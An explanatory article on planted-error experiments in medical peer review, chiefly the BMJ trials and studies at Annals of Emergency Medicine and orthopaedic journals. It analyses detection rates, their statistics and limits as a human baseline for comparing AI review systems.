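# How many deliberately planted errors human peer reviewers find, and what the figures mean as a baseline for AI

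## What a planted-error experiment measures

Schroter, Black and colleagues tested peer reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal, on three manuscripts, each with nine major errors deliberately written into it. The reviewers reported on average about three of the nine errors in each manuscript (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, 2008).

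In peer review, outside experts assess a manuscript before a journal decides whether to publish it. Since the 1990s, a few medical journals have run experiments to find out how many mistakes reviewers catch. The researchers deliberately put mistakes, called planted errors, into a manuscript, send this test paper to reviewers, and count how many of the planted errors the reviews mention. The count covers only planted errors, although journals want reviewers to catch natural errors, the ones that authors make themselves.

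### What reviewers and editors do

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which issues recommendations for medical journals, defines peer review as the critical assessment of submitted manuscripts by experts who are usually not on the editorial staff (*Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*). *The Peer Review Process* (Drozdz and Ladomery, 2024) describes the usual steps. An editor first looks at the submission and may reject it immediately. Otherwise the editor invites reviewers who know the field; two is the generally accepted minimum. Each reviewer receives the manuscript in confidence and writes a free-text report, generally with a list of major and minor points. Hardly any journals pay reviewers. After reading the reports, the editor rejects the manuscript or asks the authors to revise it. Immediate acceptance is very rare.

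Reviewers have more to consider than errors. The questions in BMJ's *How to peer review* begin with what the article contributes, whether it reads well, whether it is original and whether it matters to clinicians, patients or policymakers. Questions about scientific reliability come next, covering whether the design suits the research question, whether the authors describe the participants and methods adequately, whether the results are credible and whether the data warrant the conclusions. BMJ does not ask reviewers to list every fault, and a report can be useful without such a list. Editors may not even ask for what a flawed study most needs. *The most important tasks for peer reviewers evaluating a randomized controlled trial* reports a mismatch between the most important tasks and the ones that journal editors most often request.

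Editors decide whether to publish a manuscript. Under the ICMJE recommendations, a journal need not follow its reviewers' advice, favourable or not, and an editor may decide on grounds unrelated to quality, such as whether the subject suits the journal. BMJ's *Guidance from our Editors* says that the BMJ's editorial team considers each review together with the others it has commissioned. If one reviewer misses an error, another may therefore still report it, and an editor can reject a manuscript after learning of only one or two of its faults.

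### Why natural errors do not give a rate

Calculating the rate at which reviewers catch errors requires knowing the total number of errors in the manuscript. Nobody knows that total for the natural errors in ordinary submissions, so counting the ones that reviewers catch doesn't give a rate.

Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, came about as close as anyone could to a full count of the discrepancies in a paper. They chose a published heart-failure study that they already knew had many discrepancies, meaning statements or results that cannot both be true. One example is a figure of 18.1% in a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient accounts for half a percentage point. After prolonged analysis, they had a list of 37. They then asked 260 readers, half of them medical students, to examine the tables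 and figures, and the readers found two more that the researchers had missed.

The article has 39 known discrepancies, and there may be more. The 260 readers had 260 × 39 = 10,140 chances to spot one and succeeded 474 times, a rate of 4.7%. If the article contained another 11 that nobody has yet seen, the same 474 successes would come out of 13,000 chances, and the rate would fall to 3.6%. A detection rate for natural errors is therefore at best an upper limit, since any undiscovered errors would lower it. These discrepancies could at least be checked with arithmetic. Faults such as drawing too strong a conclusion from a weak study are even harder to count because, as Cole and colleagues observe, whether an author has done so is open to debate.

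Withdrawn papers are another source of natural errors. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, on papers withdrawn from arXiv, a server where researchers post manuscripts. The advantage is that real authors made these mistakes in real work. But such a collection contains only mistakes that somebody has already noticed, so it is likely to leave out the hardest ones to see.

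Omissions, where a paper leaves out something it needed to say, are a partial exception. Checklists such as CONSORT, a reporting standard for clinical trials, specify in advance what a report should contain, so anyone can count the gaps in a manuscript. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of trials. Checklists are much less help when a paper fully describes a bad design.

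### Two ways to make a test paper

Experimenters who plant the errors know how many there are, so they can calculate the share that reviewers find. There are two ways to get a manuscript for the experiment.

Researchers can invent a manuscript for the experiment or add errors to a real paper. Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, investigated whether a fictitious manuscript could be used to evaluate reviewers' performance. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, the first report of the BMJ experiment, used three published papers. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and any mention of where the study took place, and added 14 errors to each paper. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes the same approach with five papers from *Neurology*.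 The researchers added ten errors to each paper by breaking reporting guidelines, and they chose papers old enough that the residents, doctors in specialist training, would probably not have read them.

Experimenters who invent a manuscript control every sentence, and no reviewer can look up the original. However, they have to make up a plausible study, with data that are consistent except where they intend an error. A real paper is already plausible, but it may contain natural errors, and a reviewer who reports one of those has done good work that the list of planted errors does not cover. Some BMJ reviewers searched the literature and discovered, despite the disguise, that the test papers came from published articles. According to Schroter and colleagues, some of them then assumed that the paper must be good, while others realised that someone had tampered with it and looked harder.

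Experiments of either type are uncommon. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, covered 22 trials in biomedical publishing. Twenty used manuscripts submitted in the usual way, and only two used fictitious manuscripts with errors added.

### The randomised controlled trial

Most test papers describe a randomised controlled trial, the standard experiment for finding out whether a treatment works. Researchers randomly assign participants to a group that gets the treatment or a control group that does not. If there are enough participants, the two groups should be similar in age, severity of illness and everything else, including things nobody measured. A difference between the groups at the end is then good evidence that the treatment had an effect.

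The reasoning fails if something other than chance affects who ends up in each group. A doctor who can foresee the next assignment may steer healthier patients towards the new treatment. If many patients drop out of one group, those who remain may no longer resemble the other group. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* tells reviewers to check that the allocation was random and concealed, that the groups were similar at the start and that follow-up was adequate. These well-established rules are convenient for an experimenter because breaking one produces an error that most trained readers would accept as serious, in a place where they know to look.

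The BMJ test papers reported trials of ways to organise clinical work, such as handling medical records. Schroter and colleagues chose subjects common to all areas of health care so that few reviewers would lack the knowledge to assess them. Their experiment was also a randomised trial, in which reviewers were the participants and training in peer review was the treatment.

### From a stack of reviews to a percentage

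However the experimenters obtained the manuscript, they write errors into it and keep a list of them, which later serves as the answer key. They class an error as major if they judge it serious enough to undermine the study, and as minor otherwise. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* similarly defines a major flaw in everyday reviewing as a problem that authors must resolve before a journal can consider publication. The sorting is partly a matter of opinion. Cole and colleagues, for example, could not agree among themselves on which of their discrepancies were more serious.

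The researchers then send the test paper to reviewers. In the BMJ experiment, they handled it much like an ordinary submission, sending the journal's standard guidance and asking for a review within three weeks, but they told the reviewers that the paper was part of a study.

When the reviews come back, someone has to match each one against the list of planted errors. This takes judgement, because reviewers write free text and may hint at a problem without naming it. Schroter and colleagues had two raters score every review independently, without knowing who had written it or whether the reviewer had received training, and averaged their counts. Agreement between the raters was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the matching was not a large source of uncertainty. The raters could count only what reviewers had written down, so a reviewer who saw an error but left it out of the report got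 no credit for it.

The detection rate is the share of planted errors that a review mentions, averaged over reviewers. If a test paper has E planted errors and R reviewers return reports, and the reviewers mention m₁, m₂, … and so on up to m_R of the errors, then

**detection rate = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_R) / (R × E)**

Take a test paper with nine planted errors, numbered 1 to 9, and four reviewers:

| Reviewer | Planted errors mentioned | Count | Share of the nine |
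|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 44% |
| B | 1, 2, 5 | 3 | 33% |
| C | 1, 3, 6 | 3 | 33% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 11% |

The reviewers made 11 correct mentions out of a possible 36 (4 × 9), a detection rate of 31%. The rates on the three BMJ test papers were 29%, 30% and 33%.

Some errors are mentioned by more reviewers than others. In the example, all four reviewers mention error 1 and none mentions errors 7, 8 or 9, so no single error has a 31% chance of discovery. The editor, who reads all four reports, learns of more than 31% of the errors, because together the reports mention six of the nine, or 67%. This is the panel rate, the proportion of planted errors that at least one of several reviewers of the same paper mentions.

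The formula also doesn't count false alarms, which are reported errors that are not errors. A reviewer who objected to every sentence of a manuscript would have a detection rate close to 100% but be of no use, so a high rate means little without the number of false alarms.

### The comparison with AI

A human baseline is a measured level of human performance that researchers compare with an AI system's result. Planted errors suit this comparison because an AI system can review the same manuscript, and raters can mark its report against the same list of errors. Clanuwat (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, inserted logical contradictions into conference papers to test AI review systems, reasoning that inserted errors are unambiguous targets.

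Public accounts have begun to present results of this sort as a contest between people and machines. *Large language models found methodological errors in clinical studies better than people did* (Gomenyuk, 2026), a news story on the Russian science site N+1, reports a result of 99% for Anthropic's model Opus 5.5. *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Brian and colleagues planted errors in clinical trials and checked who could find more of them. Li grants that AI is good at spotting errors, but objects that the experiment has little in common with how life science reviewers normally work.

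Human reviewers found about 30% of the planted errors in the BMJ study, which serves here as the human baseline. When an AI system finds a larger share, this shows that it is better than human reviewers at finding errors only if the two percentages measure the same ability.

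## The BMJ experiments

The BMJ ran two planted-error experiments on its own reviewers. The first appeared in 1998 and the second in two reports, in 2004 and 2008. Smith (2006), who edited the journal during both experiments, writes in *Peer review* that the BMJ was looking for ways to improve peer review and tried to test its ideas by experiment instead of simply introducing them. Neither experiment set out to establish how many errors reviewers find.

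The experiments tested hiding authors' names from reviewers, having reviewers sign their reports, and training reviewers. Each time, the researchers randomly divided reviewers into groups, sent everyone a test paper and counted the planted errors that each group mentioned. They needed the groups to be comparable, but had less reason to worry about whether the average counts, which the detection rates come from, matched what reviewers achieve in their everyday work.

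### Hidden names and signed reports

At the time, the BMJ usually told reviewers who had written a manuscript but didn't tell authors who had reviewed it. Critics worried that this allowed bias and left reviewers unaccountable. In *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) tested hiding authors' names from reviewers to prevent bias, and having reviewers sign their reports to make them accountable.

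The researchers took a paper that had already been accepted for publication and introduced eight weaknesses. According to Smith (2015), in *The peer review drugs don't work*, the paper was only 600 words long, or one weakness for every 75 words. They sent it to 420 reviewers from the journal's database, in five groups. Only groups 1 and 2 received the paper without the authors' names and affiliations. Groups 1 and 3 had to sign their reports. Group 5 received the paper in the journal's usual way, and its members did not know they were taking part in a study. They were otherwise treated like group 4, and the published means combine the two groups.

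| Group | Authors' names | Report | Mean weaknesses found (of 8) | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hidden | Signed | 1.7 | 21% |
| 2 | Hidden | Unsigned | 2.1 | 26% |
| 3 | Shown | Signed | 1.8 | 23% |
| 4 and 5 | Shown | Unsigned | 1.9 | 24% |

The researchers received 221 reports, from 53% of the reviewers. The reports mentioned an average of two of the eight weaknesses, or 25%. This average is evidently rounded, since the means in the table give about 1.9 overall, or 24%, if the groups returned similar numbers of reports.

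Reviewers did not find more weaknesses when the authors' names were hidden or when they signed their reports. They found about 1.9 weaknesses whether or not they knew the names, and those who signed found about 0.2 fewer than those who did not. Godlee and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any of the groups.

Hiding the authors' names may have made reviewers less likely to recommend rejection (odds ratio 0.5). For example, if 60% of the reviewers who saw the names had recommended rejection, this ratio would mean that 43% of the others did. The evidence is weak because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 1.0, and 1.0 means no difference. The experiment also used only one paper, so the effect may be specific to that paper's authors.

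### The best and worst reviewers of 1998

Drozdz and Ladomery call the 1998 result striking because no reviewer spotted more than five of the eight errors. Smith, writing 17 years later, gives the same maximum and adds that the median was two and that a fifth of the reviewers found none. He puts the number of reviewers at 300, although 420 received the paper and 221 replied. His other details fit the experiment, but the figure of a fifth is best treated as approximate.

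The low average is enough to explain why no reviewer mentioned more than five weaknesses. If every reviewer had the same 25% chance of mentioning each weakness, independently of the others, about one reviewer in 240 would mention six or more, so a group of 221 would probably include one such reviewer or none.

The share of reviewers who reported no weaknesses is more informative. On the same assumption, it would have been 10%. If it was actually nearer 20%, some reviewers were much less likely than others to report a weakness, whether because they knew less, read less carefully or wrote shorter reports.

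### Knowing about the study

Most of these reviewers knew they were in a study. People sometimes behave differently when they know researchers are observing them (the Hawthorne effect). If the reviewers made a special effort for the experiment, the detection rate would be higher than in everyday reviewing.

Group 5 offers a check on this, since its members differed from group 4 only in not knowing about the study. The groups did not differ significantly, but this is only mildly reassuring. If the reports were spread evenly, each group returned about 44, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference of half a weakness, or six percentage points. *Effect of blinding and unmasking on the quality of peer review* (van Rooyen, Godlee, Evans and colleagues, 1998), another BMJ trial, looked at the quality of reviews and also found no apparent Hawthorne effect. So there is no sign that knowing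 about a study changes reviewers' performance much, which matters for the second experiment because everyone in it knew.

### The training trial

Schroter and colleagues tested whether training improves reviews. They assessed 1,256 reviewers, of whom 609 (48%) were eligible and agreed to take part. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), the second report on the trial, gives the number as 607.

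To test the effect of training, the researchers calculated that they needed 190 reviewers per group, enough to detect a difference of 0.4 points in review quality on a scale from 1 to 5. One group attended a full day of face-to-face training, another received a self-taught package in the post, and a control group received neither. The researchers balanced the groups for age, involvement in research, postgraduate training in epidemiology or statistics, and membership of a journal's editorial board, all of which earlier studies had linked to review quality.

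Nick Black, a professor of health services research who worked on the trial, created the three test papers. Each contained nine major and five minor errors, so the trial covered 27 major errors, compared with eight weaknesses in the 1998 experiment.

The trial had a fixed order:

1. Everyone who had agreed to take part reviewed paper 1, before any training.
2. Two of the three groups received their training.
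3. Two to three months later, the researchers sent paper 2 to the reviewers who had returned paper 1.
4. About six months after that, they sent paper 3 to the reviewers who had returned paper 2.

The researchers did not pay the reviewers. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviews took an average of 117 minutes for reviewers with training and about 109 for those without, with wide variation in both groups.

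Counting errors was the more reliable of the trial's two main measurements. The raters who counted errors reached an agreement of 0.91, while the pairs of editors who scored each review's overall quality on an eight-item questionnaire reached 0.65.

### About three errors in nine

The table gives one average for all reviewers and another for those who had received no training. The two are the same for paper 1, but for papers 2 and 3 the second average covers only the control group.

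| Test paper | All reviewers: major errors found (of 9) | Untrained reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.58 (29%) | 2.58 (29%) |
| 2 | 2.71 (30%) | 2.13 (24%) |
| 3 | 3.0 (33%) | 2.71 (30%) |

Reviewers found 31% of the major errors across the three papers, which is the source of the familiar "three in nine". But about two thirds of those who reviewed papers 2 and 3 had just taken a course on assessing clinical trials. Untrained reviewers averaged 27%. That average and the result for paper 1, which is also slightly below 30%, are better measures of how ordinary reviewers perform.

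The rise from 2.58 to 3.0 is hard to interpret because everyone reviewed the same papers in the same order. Reviewers may have improved with practice, or paper 3 may have been easier. The control group's results suggest that the papers did differ in difficulty. All three groups found similar numbers of errors in paper 1. Without any training, the control group's average fell to 2.13 on paper 2, which practice can't explain, and rose to 2.71 on paper 3.

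Reviewers missed an even larger share of the minor errors. Houghton's 2022 commentary *Keep calm and carry on* reports, from the 2008 paper, that reviewers found on average between 0.85 and 1.09 of the five minor errors (17% to 22%), depending on the test paper. Including these errors would lower the detection rate to somewhere between 24% and 30% of all 14. Schroter and colleagues found that including them did not change the results of the comparison between groups.

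### How much reviewers differed

Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, according to Houghton. Each paper went only to people who had returned the previous one, so 522 must be the number for paper 1 and 418 the number for paper 3.

Houghton also gives the standard deviation for paper 1, a measure of how widely reviewers varied, as 1.9 errors. With 522 reviewers, the standard error of the mean is

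**1.9 / √522 = 0.08 errors**

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.42 to 2.74 errors, or 27% to 30% of the nine. The average for paper 1 is thus quite precise. The interval allows only for chance in which reviewers took part, however, and the choice of paper matters more. Untrained reviewers found 24% of the major errors in paper 2 and 30% in paper 3, although the same person had written both sets of errors for the same purpose.

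A standard deviation of 1.9 is large for a mean of 2.58. If all the reviewers had been equally good and had mentioned each error independently of the rest, it would have been no more than 1.4, so the reviewers differed by more than chance would produce. A reviewer one standard deviation above the mean reported about 4.5 major errors, half of the total, while a reviewer one standard deviation below it reported fewer than one.

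Reviewers mentioned a mean of 2.58 major errors, with a standard deviation of 1.9, so roughly three in ten probably mentioned one or none, though the exact share depends on the shape of the distribution. Smith writes that nobody ever spotted all of the errors in the BMJ's experiments, which included more than 1,350 reviews in the training trial alone.

Smith also writes that most reviewers spotted only about a quarter of the errors. This figure fits the 1998 study well but slightly understates how many errors reviewers found in the training trial.

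### Reviewers who dropped out

Reviewers who left the trial after paper 1 had done worse on it than those who went on to complete at least one more paper. They found 2.11 major errors on average (23%), against 2.67 (30%), and recommended rejection less often (58% against 70%). Their reviews also had lower quality scores, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in paper 1. Those who went on to review paper 2 had found 2.67, and those who stopped had found 2.11, which implies that about one in six stopped. Their departure accounts for most of the apparent improvement between the first two papers. The reviewers who continued found 2.71 major errors in paper 2 on average, barely more than in paper 1, even though most of them had received training in between. Training may still have helped them if paper 2 was harder.

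*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* rates the trial as having a high risk of attrition bias, which arises when the people who leave a study differ from those who remain. This is a serious concern for the comparison between trained and untrained reviewers, but less serious for the detection rate, because the result for paper 1 includes the reviewers who later left.

That result still excludes everyone who never returned a first review. Of the 609 reviewers who agreed to take part, 87 are missing from the 522, and another 647 never enrolled. If all 734 had performed as poorly as the reviewers who later dropped out, the average for all 1,256 would have been 2.3 major errors, or 26%. That assumption is a guess, and some of the 647 were probably ineligible, but the estimate suggests that including the missing reviewers would lower the rate by only a few points.

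It isn't obvious that the rate should be adjusted for reviewers who never sent in a report. The adjustment makes sense for estimating what the average medical researcher can find, but less sense for estimating what editors get, because editors also depend on whoever agrees to review and then sends in a report. A reviewer who would have found nothing but never replies doesn't lower a journal's detection rate.

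### The researchers' own doubts

Schroter and colleagues give several reasons why the reviewers might have performed differently in the trial than in everyday work. They may have made less effort because the setting was artificial, or more because they knew they were under scrutiny. Some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to justify rejecting the paper. Those who traced the original papers may have been too trusting or unusually suspicious.

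The researchers argue that these influences probably affected all three groups equally. This is a good defence of their conclusions about training. If the setting caused every reviewer to miss one major error that they would normally have reported, each group's average would fall by one and the differences between groups would stay the same. But randomisation would not prevent the detection rate from falling by 11 percentage points, so an everyday rate of 40% would appear in the trial as 29%.

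The review times give some reason to suspect low effort. Drozdz and Ladomery put the average time for a review at six hours, about three times as long as reviewers spent in the trial. The two figures come from different sources and different kinds of manuscript, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the trial's reviewers were unpaid and knew that no author was waiting for their advice, so they had little reason to spend longer on a paper.

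The papers may also have been outside the reviewers' areas of expertise. Editors normally look for someone who knows the subject, but here hundreds of reviewers from across medicine read the same three papers. This was less of a problem because the papers covered subjects common to all of health care and the planted errors were methodological. A reader who understands randomised trials can recognise biased randomisation without being an expert on medical records. But Houghton points out that some reviewers may not have been familiar with randomised trials either and might have done better with other kinds of study.

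The test papers were also much worse than the manuscripts that BMJ reviewers usually see. Smith says that the journal rejected 60% of submissions without outside review, and an editor might well have stopped a paper with nine major errors at that stage. If a paper had only two major errors, reviewers might report a larger share of them because they would have fewer to write up, or they might overlook both because nothing else had put them on their guard. The trial can't show which is more likely, because all three papers had the same number of errors.

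The results come from reviewers for one general medical journal, all of them in the UK according to Houghton, and from one type of study, the randomised controlled trial. Schroter and colleagues caution that the reviewers may not have been typical and that the findings may not apply to other types of research.

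## Experiments at other journals

An experiment at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, an American specialist journal, is the best test of whether reviewers for journals other than the BMJ also miss about seven in ten major errors.

### The propranolol paper

Baxt and colleagues wrote a manuscript about an invented double-blind, placebo-controlled trial, claiming that intravenous propranolol reduced the pain of acute migraine. They planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it and sent it to all 262 *Annals* reviewers, of whom 203 (78%) returned a review. In each BMJ experiment, only about half of the people approached took part, so the *Annals* results are less likely to describe only the keenest reviewers.

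All but four of the reviewers recommended what the editor should do with the paper:

| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found (of 10) | Minor errors found (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17.3% | 11.8% |
| Revise | 67 | 29.6% | 22.0% |
| Reject | 117 | 39.1% | 25.2% |

Weighting each row by its number of reviewers gives the detection rate for major errors:

**(15 × 17.3% + 67 × 29.6% + 117 × 39.1%) / 199 = 34%**

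The same calculation for minor errors gives 23%. Both rates are slightly higher than in the BMJ training trial, where reviewers found 31% of the major errors, or 27% without training. A gap of three to seven percentage points is about as large as the differences between the BMJ's own test papers, so it isn't evidence that the *Annals* reviewers were better.

Reviewers who recommended rejection reported an average of 3.9 major errors, compared with 1.7 for those who recommended acceptance. Presumably many recommended rejection because of the errors they had found, but some may have decided against the paper first and then listed more of its faults to justify the decision. Even the reviewers who recommended rejection missed six in ten of the major errors.

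Only 15 of the 199 reviewers (8%) recommended acceptance, so the editor got better advice than a detection rate of 34% might suggest. More worryingly, Baxt and colleagues found that 68% of the reviewers did not realise that the paper's results failed to support its conclusions. Even if all of the roughly 65 reviewers who did realise this recommended rejection, at least 52 others must have recommended it without noticing the problem. They were right to reject the paper, but the editor and the authors would not have learned from their reports that its central claim was unfounded.

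### Editors' ratings and planted errors

A test paper might measure a skill that has little to do with a reviewer's everyday work. Callaham, who also worked on the propranolol study, compared reviewers' performance on a test paper with their everyday reviews in a 1998 paper in *JAMA*. Over three and a half years, a journal's editors rated every review they received on a scale from 1 to 5. The data covered 395 reviewers who had each assessed at least three manuscripts, and who together wrote 4,161 reviews of 973 manuscripts.

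Of these reviewers, 124 had also reviewed a fictitious manuscript, very probably the propranolol paper. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many of its flaws as poorly rated ones. The correlation between reviewers' average ratings and the number of flaws they reported was 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

A correlation of 0.53 means that differences in ratings account for 28% (0.53²) of the variation in the number of flaws reported. The true correlation is probably higher, because both measurements are imprecise. Editors' ratings of the same reviewer varied considerably between manuscripts, and the flaw counts came from a single test paper. Much of what editors value in a review, such as advice on improving the manuscript, has nothing to do with finding errors, which also lowers the correlation. The result is good evidence that tests with planted errors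 measure something that matters in ordinary reviewing, but it doesn't show that reviewers find the same share of natural errors.

Callaham also looked for simpler signs of a good reviewer, including how often the reviewer recommended acceptance and how often the editor's decision matched the reviewer's advice. Neither was closely related to editors' ratings or to the number of flaws the reviewer reported. In the propranolol experiment, by contrast, reviewers who recommended acceptance found the fewest errors, but they were all judging the same very bad paper. Across many manuscripts of varying quality, a reviewer who often recommends acceptance may have received better ones.

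These results are from the 1990s, and reviewers may have changed since. Callaham followed the *Annals* reviewers until 2008 and reported the results in a conference abstract, published in the Peer Review Congress' *2009 Abstracts* (2009). Editors rated 14,808 reviews by 1,498 people. Individual reviewers got slightly worse, by about 0.04 points a year on the five-point scale, but new recruits were better and the group's average did not change. If the ratings were as closely related to error detection in 2008 as they had been ten years earlier, and editors did not become stricter or more lenient, the journal's detection rate probably did not change much either.

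### Positive results

Two later trials used planted errors to test whether reviewers are biased. In *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review* (2010), Emerson and colleagues tested whether reviewers prefer studies in which the treatment works. They sent a fictitious manuscript to reviewers for two orthopaedic journals, *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* and *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*.

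The manuscript described a trial of antibiotics for preventing infection after surgery, with 3,308 patients. All supposedly received a dose before the operation, and half received antibiotics for another 24 hours. The researchers wrote two versions that differed only in their results. In the positive version one treatment led to fewer infections, and in the no-difference version neither did better. Science News' *Journal bias*, a report from the conference where the team presented its results, says that both versions contained the same five errors in the same places, and that the errors were subtle enough to require careful reading by a trained reviewer.

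The researchers randomly assigned 238 reviewers to one version or the other, and 210 (88%) returned a review. The reviewers knew they might receive a test manuscript during the year and could opt out, but nobody told them when it arrived. This is an advantage over the BMJ training trial, where everyone knew the paper was part of a study.

| | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
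| Recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Mean errors found (of 5) | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Detection rate | 8% | 17% |
| Mean score for the methods section | 8.24 | 7.53 |

Reviewers of the no-difference version found twice as many errors as reviewers of the positive version (P < 0.001). They also gave the methods section a lower score, although it was identical in both versions. Reviewers were evidently less critical of the manuscript when it reported a positive result. Detection rates for the same errors can therefore differ greatly depending on what the rest of the paper says.

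Reviewers who disliked the no-difference version may have listed more faults to justify rejecting it. This could explain part of the result, but probably not all of it. If reviewers who recommended publication found 0.41 errors on average, whichever version they read, the 20% who did not recommend the no-difference version would have had to find an average of 2.6 of the five errors to bring that version's overall average up to 0.85. That is over six times as many as the other reviewers would have found. It is more likely that many reviewers who recommended publishing the no-difference version had also read it more critically.

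The preference for positive results was stronger at *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*. According to the Peer Review Congress abstract, 98% of reviewers there recommended the positive version and 71% the no-difference version. At *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the reviewers regularly worked for both journals, so the two groups are unlikely to have differed much in skill.

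Both detection rates are far below the BMJ's. Reviewers of the positive version found an average of 0.41 errors, so at least 59% of them found none. But the researchers had set out to write a report of a well-designed trial that followed the CONSORT reporting standard and had plenty of patients. Reviewers who recommended publishing it were therefore not necessarily wrong, unlike those who recommended accepting the propranolol paper.

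Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, told Science News about a similar effect in a much older experiment. His team had planted statistical and other minor errors in a paper and sent it to Scandinavian reviewers in English or in their own language. Those who read the English version rated the paper more highly and missed more of the errors. They may have taken English as a sign of quality, or read less carefully in a foreign language.

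### Famous authors

Okike and colleagues (2016) tested whether reviewers are easier on well-known authors. They again planted five subtle errors in a fictitious manuscript, this one about communication and safety during surgery. Between June 2014 and August 2015, *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* sent it to reviewers who, as in the antibiotic trial, knew only that a study would take place and that they could opt out. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports that the supposed authors were two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Of the 119 reviewers, 62 saw the authors' names and 57 did not.

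The researchers expected the names to make reviewers less likely to find the errors, according to the trial's registry entry, MedPath's *Testing for the Presence of Authorship Bias in Peer Review*. They did not register the trial in advance, because reviewers might have come across the entry and realised the manuscript was fake. They also chose team training in the operating room as the topic, because reviewers could not immediately put it into practice at their own hospitals. Afterwards, they told the reviewers which manuscript had been the test.

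Seeing the authors' names made reviewers more likely to recommend acceptance, with 87% doing so compared with 68% of those who didn't see them. Okike told the research news site Retraction Watch, in *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities* (2016), that reviewers who saw the names also gave higher scores in all eight categories, by around one point out of ten. The difference was statistically significant in seven of them.

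The number of errors found did not differ between the groups. Reviewers in both groups found an average of less than one of the five errors, or under 20%, which left little room for a difference. If the counts varied about as much as expected by chance alone, the trial had roughly an 85% chance of detecting a difference as big as the one in the antibiotic trial, but only about a one in three chance of detecting a difference half that size. A moderate effect of famous names on error detection therefore remains possible.

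The result agrees with the BMJ's 1998 experiment, in which hiding the authors' names did not help reviewers find more weaknesses. Reviewers who saw the famous names thought better of the paper, though they found no fewer of its errors than the other reviewers did. This shows that reviewers' verdicts can change without a change in the number of errors they report.

Okike told Retraction Watch that it was unclear what the low counts meant. The team had made the errors subtle so that the manuscript would still seem good, and reviewers may have been focusing on larger issues "as opposed to typos". If some of the errors were as trivial as typos, a sensible reviewer might have noticed them and left them to the journal's copy editors, so a rate below 20% would be weak evidence of careless reading.

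### Smaller studies

*How do peer reviewers of journal articles perform?* (1999), from India, describes an experiment in which seven reviewers assessed a sham paper. The study rated the reviewers on its own scale, where 0 was ideal, and their ratings ranged from 0.34 to 0.45. These ratings don't measure the share of planted errors the reviewers found, so they can't be compared with the detection rates from other experiments.

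A workshop on peer review provides a more useful result. The organisers emailed participants a report of a randomised trial containing eight deliberate errors, with specific instructions and a deadline, and 16 of the 25 returned a review. *Quality of the reviews submitted by attendees of a workshop* (2017) reports that they found between none and six of the errors, with a median of three (38%). The study gives the results for the five errors that reviewers found most often:

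| Error | Share of reviewers who found it |
|---|---|
| Wrong conclusion | 87.5% |
| Randomisation procedure | 50% |
| Written informed consent | 50% |
| Ethics committee approval | 42.8% |
| Masking (hiding who received which treatment) | 31.2% |

These five shares add up to 2.6 errors per reviewer. The other three errors could each add at most 0.31, so the mean was between 2.6 and 3.6 errors, or 33% to 44% of the eight. This is a little higher than at the BMJ and *Annals*, which is unsurprising because these reviewers had chosen to attend a workshop on reviewing and had specific instructions. With only 16 reviewers, the difference could also be due to chance.

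Fourteen of the 16 workshop participants found the wrong conclusion, whereas only about a third of the *Annals* reviewers realised that the propranolol paper's conclusions were unsupported. The workshop may have prepared participants to look for this problem, or the mistake may have been more obvious in their paper. The two results show that an error's category is a poor guide to how likely reviewers are to find it.

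### Comparing the results

The table lists the experiments that provide a detection rate or an upper limit for one. Callaham's study has no separate row because its 124 reviewers were probably among the 203 who reviewed the propranolol paper.

| Journal | Year | Reviewers | Errors planted | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ | 1998 | 221 | 8 | 25% |
| *Annals of Emergency Medicine* | 1998 | 203 | 10 major, 13 minor | 34% of major, 23% of minor |
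| BMJ (training trial) | 2008 | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 major, 5 minor in each of three papers | 29% to 33% of major, 17% to 22% of minor |
| *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* and *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* | 2010 | 210 | 5 subtle | 8% (positive version), 17% (no-difference version) |
| *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* | 2016 | 119 | 5 subtle | Under 20% |
| None (workshop) | 2017 | 16 | 8 | 38% (median) |

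The BMJ figure is typical of experiments in which researchers planted major errors in a report of a clinical trial, but not of planted errors in general. Reviewers at *Annals* found about the same share, although they worked in a different country and specialty and read a paper by different experimenters. The orthopaedic reviewers found far fewer.

An average of the rows would not be a reliable single rate for human reviewers, because it would depend mostly on which errors the experimenters chose to plant. Reviewers found 34% of the major errors in the *Annals* experiment and about 12% of the subtle errors in the antibiotic trial. The two experiments had almost the same number of reviewers, so the average is 23%, which is not close to either result. If Emerson and colleagues had planted ten major errors instead of five subtle ones, the average would probably have been much higher with the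 same reviewers.

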